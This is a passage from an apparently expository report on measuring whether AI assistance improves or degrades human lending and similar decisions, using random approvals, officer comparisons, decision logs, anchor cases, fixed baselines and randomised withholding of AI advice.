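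A South African lender has tried something very close to this. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes an experiment at the company, which made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200% and rejected half of its new applicants. Its senior managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Loan officers sorted their rejections into hopeless and marginal ones, and a computer then randomly chose some of the marginal ones for them to approve. The experiment included 787 applicants, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that the extra loans made money, though considerably less than the company's ordinary loans. Borrowers who got them were also more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry. The managers were probably right, but they could not have learned this from data on existing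 borrowers alone.

The officers, however, approved only 53% of the applicants the computer selected. Management had told them to follow it in every case, but their pay rewarded caution. If they approved the safer applicants, the repayment records make rejected applicants look better than they were. A bank that wants to know how rejected applicants would have repaid has to make the lottery binding, and should leave those loans out of the officers' bonus calculations.

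The sorting step can hide drift. If the AI gradually persuades officers that a certain kind of sound business is hopeless, those businesses drop out of the borderline group and the sample misses them. To guard against this, the bank can give every refused application that is lawful and not fraudulent some chance of approval, for instance 1 in 5 for borderline cases and 1 in 100 for the rest. It then weights each sampled loan by the inverse of that chance, so a borderline loan represents 5 applicants and any other represents 100.

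Random approval also gives the bank a standard against which to judge cheaper methods. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample the "acid test" for any technique that infers how refused applicants would have behaved, but notes that it is very costly. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used a sample from a micro-lender that had approved some loans at random. They found that inferring the missing outcomes improved a scoring model only slightly, and that correcting how the lender evaluates its model helped more. Their evaluation method assigns each refused applicant a probability of default from prior knowledge, fills in the missing outcomes at random many times, and averages the results. When they used it to decide how many applicants to accept, profit rose by about 8%. The method could mislead a bank that uses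 it for monitoring if the prior probabilities came from the AI whose influence the bank wants to check, because an over-cautious AI's estimates would make its caution look justified.

How long a lender should keep making loans to learn a group's repayment rate depends on how it values future profits. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, analyses a lender facing identical applicants whose repayment rate it can learn only by lending. If the lender discounts future profits, its best policy is to lend while the evidence looks good enough and stop permanently once it doesn't. If it cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always lend with some probability, however bad the evidence. Wei assumes a constant repayment rate, but real rates change, and a lender that has stopped lending to a group will not find out. The case for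 permanently lending to a small sample therefore seems stronger in practice than in the model.

### Comparing lenient and strict officers

Random approval is unacceptable in some fields. No hospital would decide at random whether to continue life support. But where several people make the same kind of decision, the records may already contain some of the missing outcomes, because a lenient loan officer may have approved applicants whom a stricter colleague would have refused.

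Say that the bank hands out applications at random, so that officers receive similar cases on average. Each of two officers gets 500. The lenient one approves 300, of which 15 default, and the strict one approves 225, of which 10 default. (These are the desk's two quarters divided by four.) Then

default rate of the extra loans = difference in defaults / difference in approvals = 5/75 = 6.7%.

This is below break-even, which shows, without any experimental loans, that the strict officer is refusing too many businesses.

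Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when this kind of comparison is valid. Officers must differ in how readily they approve applicants. Which officer gets a case must have nothing to do with the applicant's unrecorded traits, so a bank that sends its hardest files to its most senior officer can't use the method. The choice of officer must affect repayment only through the approval decision, a condition that fails if the lenient officer also coaches her borrowers.

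Even then, the 6.7% describes the 75 extra businesses only if the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves. Extending it to similar applicants whom both officers refuse requires the stronger assumption that, roughly, no unrecorded trait affects both an applicant's risk and how much officers disagree about her. Messy accounts could easily affect both. Chen, Li and Mao consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong for most purposes, and derive upper and lower limits for use when those conditions fail.

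Himabindu Lakkaraju and her colleagues proposed a related method, contraction, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea to compare an algorithm with judges setting bail. It tests whether officers refuse the right businesses, rather than the right number of them. The bank takes the lenient officer's 300 loans, whose outcomes it knows, ranks them by the AI's risk score, and removes the riskiest 75. That leaves 225, as many as the strict officer approved. If 8 of the 75 had defaulted, 7 defaults remain, compared with the strict officer's 10, so the AI's ranking has done better than the strict officer's judgment at the same approval rate. However, the lenient officer had already refused 200 applications, perhaps for reasons the AI couldn't see, so her judgment also helped keep the number of defaults down to 7.

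These comparisons cost the bank almost nothing, but they have little statistical power to detect slow decline. A difference of 5 defaults between two officers has a standard error of about 5. With one such pair, the bank would need around 30 quarters before a typical result lay two standard errors below break-even. With two pairs, which would be the whole desk, it would need about 15. Sampling 60 borderline refusals a quarter would reduce this to seven quarters.

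A more serious problem is that all the officers use the same AI. If it makes them all more cautious, even the most lenient officer refuses more businesses, and the gap between officers may shrink. The bank then has less to compare when it most needs the comparison, and no officer has results for the businesses that they all now refuse.

### When everyone refuses

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. If officers approve only one in five businesses of a certain type, each approved business counts five times. This method fails for types that officers never approve, because there are no observed outcomes to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that selective labels will often produce such gaps, because experts refuse the clearest cases every time. New Hampshire law, for example, can make people arrested for murder ineligible for release before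 trial.

They propose trusting the experts in those cases. If a statistical model of past decisions gives a case less than a 5% chance of acceptance, they record the experts' implied prediction as though it were the outcome. In the hotline's real data, limited to the first referral for each child, this made no difference to overall accuracy in predicting outcomes, probably because workers screened out few reports with that much consistency. In a partly simulated version of the data, where workers consistently screened out many reports, a model trained only on observed outcomes failed badly on the missing cases, and its errors showed up only when the test included the filled-in cases.

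This may be a sensible way to train a model, but it is close to useless for monitoring decisions, because agreement can come from a shared mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point in their 2021 paper, and add that we can't tell from the observed data alone whether consistent experts are correct. If an AI persuaded every loan officer to reject sound bakeries, their decisions would be perfectly consistent, and the bank would record the bakeries as defaults.

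### Best and worst cases

A bank can calculate limits on its total loss without assuming anything about the businesses it refused. In the first year, the 800 refused businesses might all have been bad or all have been sound, so total loss was between 60 and 140 units. Two years later, with 40 defaults and 1,100 refusals, it was between 40 and 150. The change could be anything from a fall of 100 to a rise of 90, so the limits are valid but too wide to be useful.

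The limits narrow quickly once the bank is willing to say something about its applicants as a whole. In the first year 1,140 borrowers repaid, and two years later 860 did. If each quarter's 2,000 applicants included the same number of sound businesses, the missing 280 must be among the refusals. Those refusals cost 28 units and the bank saved 20 on defaults, so the loss rose by 8, and the bank can work this out without knowing the fate of any particular refused business. (Random assignment secures a similar cancellation when a bank compares decisions made with and without the AI.)

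The assumption may be wrong, but the bank can calculate how wrong it would have to be for the estimated rise to disappear. Each sound business missing from the later quarter's applicants reduces the estimate by 0.1 units, so the rise would vanish if there were 80 fewer, or 4% of all applications. If the bank judges from insolvency statistics and credit-bureau data that the number of sound applicants changed by no more than 40 in either direction, the rise is between 4 and 12 units, and the decline is real on any assumption the bank finds believable. In a recession, the bank couldn't draw this conclusion because it couldn't rule out a fall of 80 or more.

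Random variation in defaults adds further uncertainty. The estimate of 8 units has a standard error of about 11 with one quarter on each side and about 4 with eight quarters on each side.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, treat the same choice in general terms, studying how accurate and how fair an algorithm could be when some outcomes are missing. If they assume nothing about why some people's outcomes are observed and others' aren't, they get a range of possible answers. They get a single answer if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among applicants with the same recorded details, approval is unrelated to risk. Human judgment tends to break that condition. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a good score whom staff reject by hand because of a court judgment that the scoring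 model doesn't include. Loan officers also routinely act on unrecorded information when they phone an applicant's customers or distrust her business plan. For the loan desk, a range is therefore usually more trustworthy than a single figure. Liu, Molinari and Velez point out that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes could also mislead a regulator checking compliance with the EU AI Act.

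### Asking experts what would have happened

Doctors treating comatose patients after a cardiac arrest face an extreme form of the problem. If they withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients at one centre. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, hid the outcome.

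Three to five experts had read an anonymised summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues converted the answers to probabilities and averaged them for each patient. They treat the averages as a record of what experts believe, not as the truth.

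They then compared prediction models, two of which ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the hidden cases, the first model's predictions were on average 41 percentage points away from the experts' estimates, and the second's were 5 points away. Testing only how well the models ranked known outcomes would have missed this difference. The second model was closer because the researchers had trained it to match the experts, which it did by giving nearly everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who had recovered. This made it less accurate on known outcomes, where its average squared error was 0.407, against 0.116 for the first.

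Nobody can say which model is more accurate for patients whose outcomes with continued treatment were never seen. Experts who read the files may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to stop treatment, and that pessimism is self-fulfilling because patients who don't get treatment don't recover.

A bank could set up a similar panel, and its experts would have an easier task. Three senior officers might read 100 refused applications a quarter, without the AI's analysis, and estimate each one's chance of default. In the worked example, the share of refused businesses that would have defaulted falls from 50% to 38% as the bank refuses more sound ones. A competent panel should notice a change that large, even if its estimates are all somewhat too high. The bank can test the panel by mixing in files of old loans whose outcomes it knows and checking whether about 10% of the businesses given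 a 10% risk defaulted. However, good results on approved loans don't guarantee good results on refused ones. Panel members who have worked with the AI for years may also have learned to judge applications as it does.

Expert estimates are slow and expensive to collect, and Shen and colleagues don't suggest that every hospital should collect them. But these estimates may be the best option available when the outcome will never become clear, as with much of the strategy unit's work.

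### Outcomes that arrive late

If the bank's loans run for two years, it will not know how this quarter's approvals turned out until long after the supplier has changed the AI again. In the meantime, it can watch for early signs of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first six months, a growing overdraft or falling sales receipts.

Economists have a method for combining such signs, the surrogate index. The bank first takes older loans that have run their course. From these it estimates

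h(x, w) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, W = w),

the probability that an approved loan defaults, given the applicant's details x and the early indicators w. It then applies h to recent loans, for which it knows x and w but not Y, and adds up the probabilities to forecast the number of defaults. This gives a figure after six months that would otherwise take two years.

The forecast is sound under two conditions. First, whatever has changed since the older loans were made, including the AI, must affect defaults only through the applicant details and early indicators in the formula. Second, the relationship between those inputs and eventual default must be the same for old and new loans. An AI that influences approvals can violate both conditions, as a simple case with one indicator shows.

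| | Older loans | Forecast for new loans | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss an early payment | 100, of which 40% default: 40 | 70 at 40%: 28 | 70 at 40%: 28 |
| Pay on time at first | 1,100, of which 1.8% default: 20 | 1,130 at 1.8%: 21 | 1,130 at 3.5%: 40 |
| Total defaults | 60 | 49 | 68 |

In this example, the AI reads bank statements and favours businesses with plenty of cash. Such businesses rarely miss their first few payments, but some have cash only because they have put off paying suppliers or replacing worn-out equipment, and these fail in the second year. Early missed payments fall from 100 to 70 and the index forecasts a drop in defaults from 60 to 49, but actual defaults rise from 60 to 68. Paying on time used to be a sign of a healthy business, but once the AI selects for cash, it partly reflects the cash that got the business selected.

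The officers can cause the same problem without the AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that a tool built around one narrow outcome can change the criteria people use to decide. At the hotline, a model that predicts removal from home might lead call workers to overlook at-risk children whose families could manage with support. If the loan desk's managers judge officers by early missed payments, officers will learn to approve businesses that are likely to make their early payments.

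The bank can prevent some of this by using indicators that the AI has no access to, such as tax arrears or complaints from suppliers, since the AI can't select on them directly. It can also compare every old forecast with the defaults that followed, and re-estimate h on loans from the AI's own period as they mature. In the example, the bank would learn that the forecast of 49 was wrong, but only after two years. Until then, the index is a reason to look more closely at a group of loans, and a good reading should offer little reassurance.

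Early indicators exist only for loans the bank made, so on their own they cannot reveal sound businesses among the refusals. However, the early payment records of the randomly approved refusals give the bank its first evidence about refused businesses within months. The bank should read this evidence cautiously, because it estimated h on businesses its officers were willing to approve.

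## Records and baselines to set up first

A bank has to collect some information while it is making decisions, and some before it starts using the AI, because it can't get that information later. For example, it can't find out afterwards what a loan officer thought of an application before she read the AI's analysis. It also can't recover the analysis if nobody kept a copy and the supplier has since replaced the AI. Defaults are less urgent to record, because the bank's accounts will still list this year's defaults in three years.

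### The decision log

For each application, the officer first reads the file without the AI and records whether she would approve the loan and how likely she thinks a default is. Only then does the software show her the AI's analysis. A completed entry for one bakery might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Two-year loan to a bakery; copy of the file saved |
| First judgment, 10:04 | Approve; 6% chance of default |
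| AI version and settings | Version 4.2; recommends refusal above 9% |
| AI output, shown at 10:05 | Refuse; 14% chance of default; full text saved |
| Sources opened | Accounts, bank statements, invoice for a new oven; phoned the largest customer |
| Final decision, 10:26 | Approve; 7% chance of default |
| Reason for departing from the advice | The AI treated the oven, a one-off purchase, as a running cost |
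| Outcome | Due in two years |

In the notation used so far, Z = 1 and D = 0, and the bank will fill in Y when the loan ends.

The sequence follows a design for accountants in Huang, Xiao and Wang's *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026). Their software would hide the AI's output until the accountant has entered a conclusion, the evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. A separate check rejects any record whose steps are out of order. The researchers have not tested whether accountants judge better this way, so the design is only a template for record-keeping.

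The probabilities matter because the AI can influence an officer without changing her decision. If it moves her estimate from 3% to 7% and she would approve the loan at either figure, a log of decisions alone would show no effect. The bank can also score the probabilities once the loans mature.

The officer's first judgment is only a rough guide to D(0), the decision she would have made without the AI. She may read the file less carefully when she knows an analysis is coming than she would if she had to decide alone.

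*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) recommends storing the model version, its probabilities and the threshold in force in the AI's part of the entry, because a reviewer has to reconstruct the rule as well as the score. If someone lowered the threshold from 9% to 7%, the AI would recommend more refusals even though the model had not changed. The bank should also keep the AI's full text, since a more cautious tone can lead to refusals too. It should keep the inputs so that it can later rerun old cases through a new version.

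The list of sources shows how much officers still look up for themselves. The doctor who stopped ordering tests in the example by Chen and colleagues would show up in such a log straight away. (Opening a document is not the same as reading it, of course.)

If officers have to write a reason only when they depart from the AI's advice, following it becomes the quickest way to finish a file. Huang and colleagues avoid this by asking everyone how far they agree with the AI, what evidence they used that it didn't, and where their reasoning differs from the AI's. One line from every officer would probably be enough.

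At the strategy unit, the analyst would write a few lines before opening the AI's draft, including a probability where the question allows one, such as a 70% chance that the supplier will still be trading in three years. This gives the unit the separate human answer it otherwise lacks. The unit should also save the AI's draft and the final version. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people review the work of AI agents, includes a flag for whether the reviewer reworded the same decision or substituted a different one. A count of changed words can't distinguish between these edits.

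The bank also has to decide who may read the log. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. Some of them knew that an evaluator who influenced their chances of further work would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. They switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose reliance stayed private, and this lowered their accuracy (76.4% compared with 79.1%). This happened even though all the workers knew the evaluator had been told to consider only expected accuracy. Loan officers with permanent jobs may care less about being seen to rely on AI, but it seems wise to give managers only pooled figures and to keep individual agreement rates out of appraisals.

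### What a first judgment costs

Asking people to record their own answers before they see the AI's changes how they then respond to the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the first group's answers agreed with it, compared with 65% of the second group's.

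That independence helped only when the AI was wrong. In those cases, on the findings that experts dispute least, the radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time, against 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% against 96%. Overall accuracy was about the same (90% and 91%), and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. The AI alone scored 94%, so they might have gained by relying on it more. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They also found the AI less useful than the others did, and were less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

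Some experiments with other kinds of participants found a clearer benefit. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested designs that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. In a study with 199 participants, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice. One of the designs asked people for a decision before showing them the AI's, according to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). Fogliato and colleagues also cite an experiment in which it made no difference whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's decision.

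The extra time an independent reading takes is uncertain. Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individuals ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a real difference between the groups could easily have gone undetected. If an independent reading took a loan officer five extra minutes, 2,000 applications would add about 167 hours of work a quarter.

The bank could instead ask for a first judgment on a randomly chosen fifth of applications, which would take 33 hours. Comparing these with the other four fifths would show how much asking changes final decisions. The bank should keep the share constant, whatever it chooses. If it started asking in the second year, agreement with the AI might drop by several points, and a manager could mistake this for growing scepticism.

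Huang and colleagues warn that such steps can become a formality. After two years, an officer may be entering "approve, 5%" on every file before opening it. The bank can detect this by checking whether first estimates still vary from file to file and still predict defaults.

### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Suppose the bank could measure its total loss every quarter and investigated whenever the loss rose by more than 3 units from the previous quarter. The rise from 100 to 110 units over eight quarters averages 1.25 units a quarter, so the bank would never investigate (ignoring chance variation). It would also miss a rise of 24 units over the same period if the loss rose by 3 units each quarter. If the bank instead compared each quarter's loss with a fixed baseline of 100, the rise to 110 would exceed the 3-unit limit in the third quarter.

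Drug regulators call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. An update was acceptable if it improved one of two accuracy measures and worsened the other by no more than 5 percentage points. The simulated manufacturer repeatedly submitted updates that worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25, alternating which measure got worse. Each update was within the limit, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Accuracy consistently declined under a policy that compared each version with the last approved one, while policies that compared it with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

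Comparing only with the original version also has a drawback. In another simulation, the versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing only with the original did worst, about as badly as approving everything, presumably because a version could lose most of the gains and still match the original. At the loan desk, if the loss fell from 100 to 90 and then rose back to 100, a comparison with the first year would not show that decisions had got worse. The bank should therefore keep its first baseline permanently and add a second fixed one if decisions settle at a better level.

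A single quarter is too short for a baseline. The estimated rise of 8 units in the earlier example had a standard error of about 11 with one quarter on each side. The baseline quarter, with 60 defaults, contributes about 8.5 units of chance variation, and the later quarter, with 40, contributes about 7 (√(8.5² + 7²) ≈ 11). Including more quarters after the baseline reduces the 7 but does not change the 8.5. Using a full year as the baseline halves the 8.5 to about 4.3.

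Ideally, the bank saves a year of records from before the AI and another from just after its arrival, since each allows a different comparison. The drop in the Polish colonoscopy study showed up only in comparison with figures from before the AI. The bank should also keep the raw records and the written definitions. If its finance department later counts a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, the bank can recompute the old figures from payment records, but not from an annual summary.

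### Anchor cases

For many decisions, the best available measure is a grade from someone who reads the file without knowing the outcome. But the graders' standards can also drift. If a panel of senior officers marks 12% of decisions as unsound in the baseline year and 20% two years later, the decisions may have become worse, or the panel may have become stricter.

Anchor cases, which are decisions from the baseline year, can separate these explanations. The panel grades them again, mixed in with new decisions, without knowing which are which.

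| Share marked unsound | Baseline year | Later: decisions worse | Later: graders stricter | Later: decisions worse, graders laxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New decisions | 12% | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Anchor cases | 12% | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| Gap | 0 | 8 points | 0 | 8 points |

The last column shows the most worrying case, which is plausible if the graders also work with the AI every day and have got used to its way of arguing. Anyone who looked only at the new decisions would see no change.

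The change in decision quality is the gap in grades between new decisions and anchor cases when the same people grade both at the same time. Comparing the anchor cases' new grades with their original ones shows only whether grading standards have changed. With 200 decisions of each kind, the gap between new decisions and anchor cases has a standard error of roughly 3 to 4 points, so a gap of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

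TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science, offers a working model for this because it has to compare written answers from years apart. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes how each country's scorers regrade 200 old answers per question as part of their ordinary work, using an unchanged scoring guide. Everyone who grades those questions takes part. In the 2019 round, TIMSS reported that old and new scores for fourth-grade mathematics agreed 97% of the time on average.

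Loan files will not reach that level. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) accepts 60% agreement on a complex piece of writing marked on a six-point scale. For simple questions, it investigates if agreement across years differs by more than 8% from the earlier agreement between two scorers, or if kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is 0.7 or lower.

The loan desk makes 8,000 decisions in its baseline year. It could set aside 1,000 at random and use 50 a quarter, which would last five years without any grader seeing a file twice. Someone outside the desk should hold the files, and nobody should use them to train staff or the AI. Before each grading, that person removes names, dates and anything else that would show a file is old. The grading guide also has to stay the same. NCES keeps a written history of how scorers have handled each question, and it has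 no cross-year figures for its 2008 arts assessment because the scoring procedures had changed.

It is tempting to include extra unsound decisions, since they are rare and informative. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show that choosing old cases by their original grade can make the usual statistics misleading. Suppose the graders' standards haven't changed, but they are imperfect. They mark a decision unsound again 70% of the time if they did so originally, and 4% of the time if they originally called it sound. In a random sample with 12% unsound, the share stays at 12%. In a sample that is half unsound, it falls from 50% to 37%, and the graders appear to have gone soft. Weighting the two groups back to 12% and 88% corrects the average, although Donoghue and colleagues caution that standard significance tests may still be unreliable.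 (In the random sample, the two rounds agree on 93% of files, yet kappa is only 0.66, because most agreement on sound decisions would occur by chance.)

Anchor cases work only if a change in grading standards affects old and new files alike. This may not hold if graders are lenient towards fluent AI writing and most of the anchors predate it, so the set should include files from both before and after the AI was introduced. Anchors are harder to use in the strategy unit, because graders can tell when a merger assessment was written and may know how the merger ended. With only 60 assessments a year, the unit should keep all of them as anchors, prefer those whose outcomes are still little known, and expect only a rough answer.

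### Indicators that are cheap to collect

The log also provides several other figures with almost no extra work, including agreement and override rates, and managers will probably look at these first. If the log includes officers' first judgments, the bank can measure separately how often officers agree with the AI before they see its advice and how often they reject the advice afterwards. Otherwise, the agreement rate is just 100% minus the override rate.

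| Trend | Benign explanation | Harmful explanation | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgments agree with the AI more often | The AI has improved, or officers have learned from it | Officers have picked up its mistakes | Blind grades for files where both agree |
| Officers override the AI less often | The AI makes fewer errors | Officers check less | The share of known AI errors they catch |
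| Review time falls | Practice, or clearer analyses | Skimming | Blind grades for quick and slow reviews, and sources opened |
| Analysts edit drafts less | The drafts are better | Analysts pass on whatever they get | Blind grades for drafts and final versions |
| User satisfaction rises | The AI is more useful | The AI asks for less thought | Graded quality of the same users' decisions |

The AI's error rate is a rough benchmark for how often people should override it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), the AI's answers were right 70% of the time, so the researchers reasoned that people should accept about 70% of them. They also checked separately how well people judged the wrong answers.

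Separating cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong can change the meaning of a trend. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when it explained itself, but much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions on which the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. A bank that sees agreement rising should therefore have graders determine whether the AI was right in a sample of files.

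Review time is a weak indicator in both directions. The freelancers whose reliance on AI was visible spent about 10% longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. In the experiment with explanations, people spent much longer on the most persuasive explanations but didn't make noticeably better decisions. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* also cites a study in which people spent extra time on cases where the AI was wrong and still did worse on them than on the rest. A sharp fall in review time is worth investigating, but steady review time is only weak evidence that decision quality has held.

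Higher satisfaction can even accompany worse decisions. Participants in Buçinca and Malaya's experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them accepting wrong advice. A supplier that changes its product to raise user ratings could easily remove the features that make officers think.

### Starting late

An organisation that has used AI for years without recording a baseline can still try to reconstruct one by asking people to work without AI for a while, but this gets harder the longer it waits. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment on how AI affects the speed of experienced software developers. The developers proposed tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of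 those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. It concluded that its results were unreliable evidence of AI's current effect and most likely understated how much AI helped.

An organisation that starts late can still recover many of these records. The bank has its old applications, decisions and repayment records. Nobody graded the old decisions at the time, but the anchor comparison doesn't depend on the original grades. The panel can grade a few hundred decisions from before the AI was introduced alongside recent ones, and the difference in grades estimates how much decision quality has changed. The main risk is that the old files are incomplete. An officer who phoned a customer may have left no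 note of the call, which would make her decision look less well founded than it was. The strategy unit can probably recover drafts and edits from its document histories, and the supplier may still have records of which AI version ran when.

Nobody can recover the officers' first judgments from those years. Asking them now what they would have thought is a poor substitute, and METR found that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up were quite unreliable. The bank should start the log at once and treat the coming year as a baseline, which will let it detect further decline but not decline that has already happened.

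It can also measure how well officers decide without the AI today. METR's suggestions for its own study include shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. A bank has one advantage over METR because it can assign the files itself. It should still record every file that an officer delays or hands back, since those may be the files where she has come to depend most on the AI.

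## Withholding the AI at random

Officers' first judgments show only part of how they decide alone. To learn more, the bank can withhold the AI's analysis from some applications, called the withheld group. Because these applications are chosen at random, they resemble the others in everything but the AI. Both groups also face the same economy, so the bank won't mistake a recession for an effect of the AI.

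Selective labels are still a problem, because the bank never learns which refused businesses in either group would have repaid. But Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that the bank can estimate the difference in loss between assisted and unassisted decisions, even though it can't estimate either loss by itself.

### Why the missing outcomes cancel

Suppose the loan desk shows the AI's analysis for 1,000 of a quarter's applications and withholds it for the other 1,000.

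| | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown (Z = 1) | 640 | 38 | 602 | 360 |
| AI withheld (Z = 0) | 600 | 30 | 570 | 400 |

Let S be the share of applicants who would repay if approved. The bank doesn't know S, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The officers either approve or refuse each sound applicant, so in each group

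share sound and refused = S − share sound and approved.

The bank can observe the last term, because it is the share of applications that became repaid loans. Putting this into the formula for expected loss gives, for z = 1 or 0,

R(z) = Pr(Y = 1, D = 0 | Z = z) + ℓ × [S − Pr(Y = 0, D = 0 | Z = z)].

When the bank subtracts R(0) from R(1), the unknown ℓS appears in both and drops out. What remains is

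R(1) − R(0) = (difference in share defaulted) − ℓ × (difference in share repaid).

Here that is 0.008 − 0.032ℓ. If refusing a sound business costs as much as a default (ℓ = 1), assistance lowers the loss by 0.024 per application. At the bank's own ℓ of 0.1, it raises the loss by 0.0048. The officers approve 40 more businesses with the AI, and defaults rise by 8, a fifth of the number of extra loans. This 20% rate is above the break-even rate of 9% for ℓ = 0.1 but below the 50% for ℓ = 1. At ℓ = 0.25, assistance leaves the loss unchanged.

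Trying out different values of S shows why the bank doesn't need to know it:

| Sound applicants per 1,000 (unknown) | Loss with AI, ℓ = 0.1 | Loss without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 4.8 |
| 850 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 4.8 |
| 950 | 72.8 | 68.0 | 4.8 |

In statisticians' terms, the difference is identified, meaning that enough data would pin it down, while the two losses are not.

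### What the proof assumes

The bank has to assign the AI at random, and every application must have some chance of being in either group. If officers chose which files to decide without the AI, they might choose easy ones, and S would no longer be the same in both groups. The proof does not require the officers' decisions on applications to be random or based on recorded reasons.

This design assumes that the AI's analysis affects repayment only through the decision to approve or refuse. To meet this assumption, Ben-Michael and colleagues use single-blinding, so the people being decided about don't know whether the decider saw the AI's output. The assumption may not have held perfectly in their bail trial, because some defendants could have heard about the risk score from their lawyers. According to Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation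 of the PSA-DMF*, defence lawyers had the score whenever the judge did. Knowing the score seems unlikely to have changed many defendants' behaviour after release.

The proof also assumes no spillovers between cases, meaning that an officer's decision on one file does not depend on whether she saw the AI's analysis on earlier ones. This is the hardest assumption to defend when the same officers use the AI for years.

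Finally, the measure counts only what would have happened after an approval. A refused bakery that closes for lack of money adds the same 0.1 units to the loss as one that borrows elsewhere and thrives.

### What the bail trial found

Dane County's court withheld the risk score from hearings with odd case numbers. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed data from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, with 943 cases decided without the score and 948 with it. The judge's decisions matched the score's recommendation somewhat more often when it was available, but were wrong about as often with it as without it. When the judge and the score disagreed, the score's recommendation was usually harsher. In 20.7% of the unassisted cases, the score recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without payment, while the reverse happened in 9.4%.

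The final report by Griffin and colleagues covers the whole trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and shows the same pattern. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge had the score and 58% when the judge did not. But across the whole trial, 28% of people whose judge had the score went on to commit a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose judge did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

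Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people, and bail itself deterred hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would offend or miss court if released without payment but not if they had to pay bail. With so few people to deter, even much better decisions would barely have changed the crime rate, so comparing crime rates is a weak test of decision quality. The measure in the proof also showed no improvement, and it doesn't have this weakness because it depends on whether the judge required bail from the right people, regardless of what the bail achieved.

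The AI can help in some cases even if its average effect is zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when to show the score. The rule they found shows it only for people who have fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime, and a warning flag for violence. They estimate that this rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

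### What the AI would have done alone

The same trial can provide some evidence about letting the AI decide, although the AI decided none of the cases. In the example, suppose the AI recommends approving 650 of the 1,000 applications in each group. In the assisted group, the officers approve 620 of these and refuse 30. They also approve 20 businesses against the AI's advice, of which 3 default and 17 repay.

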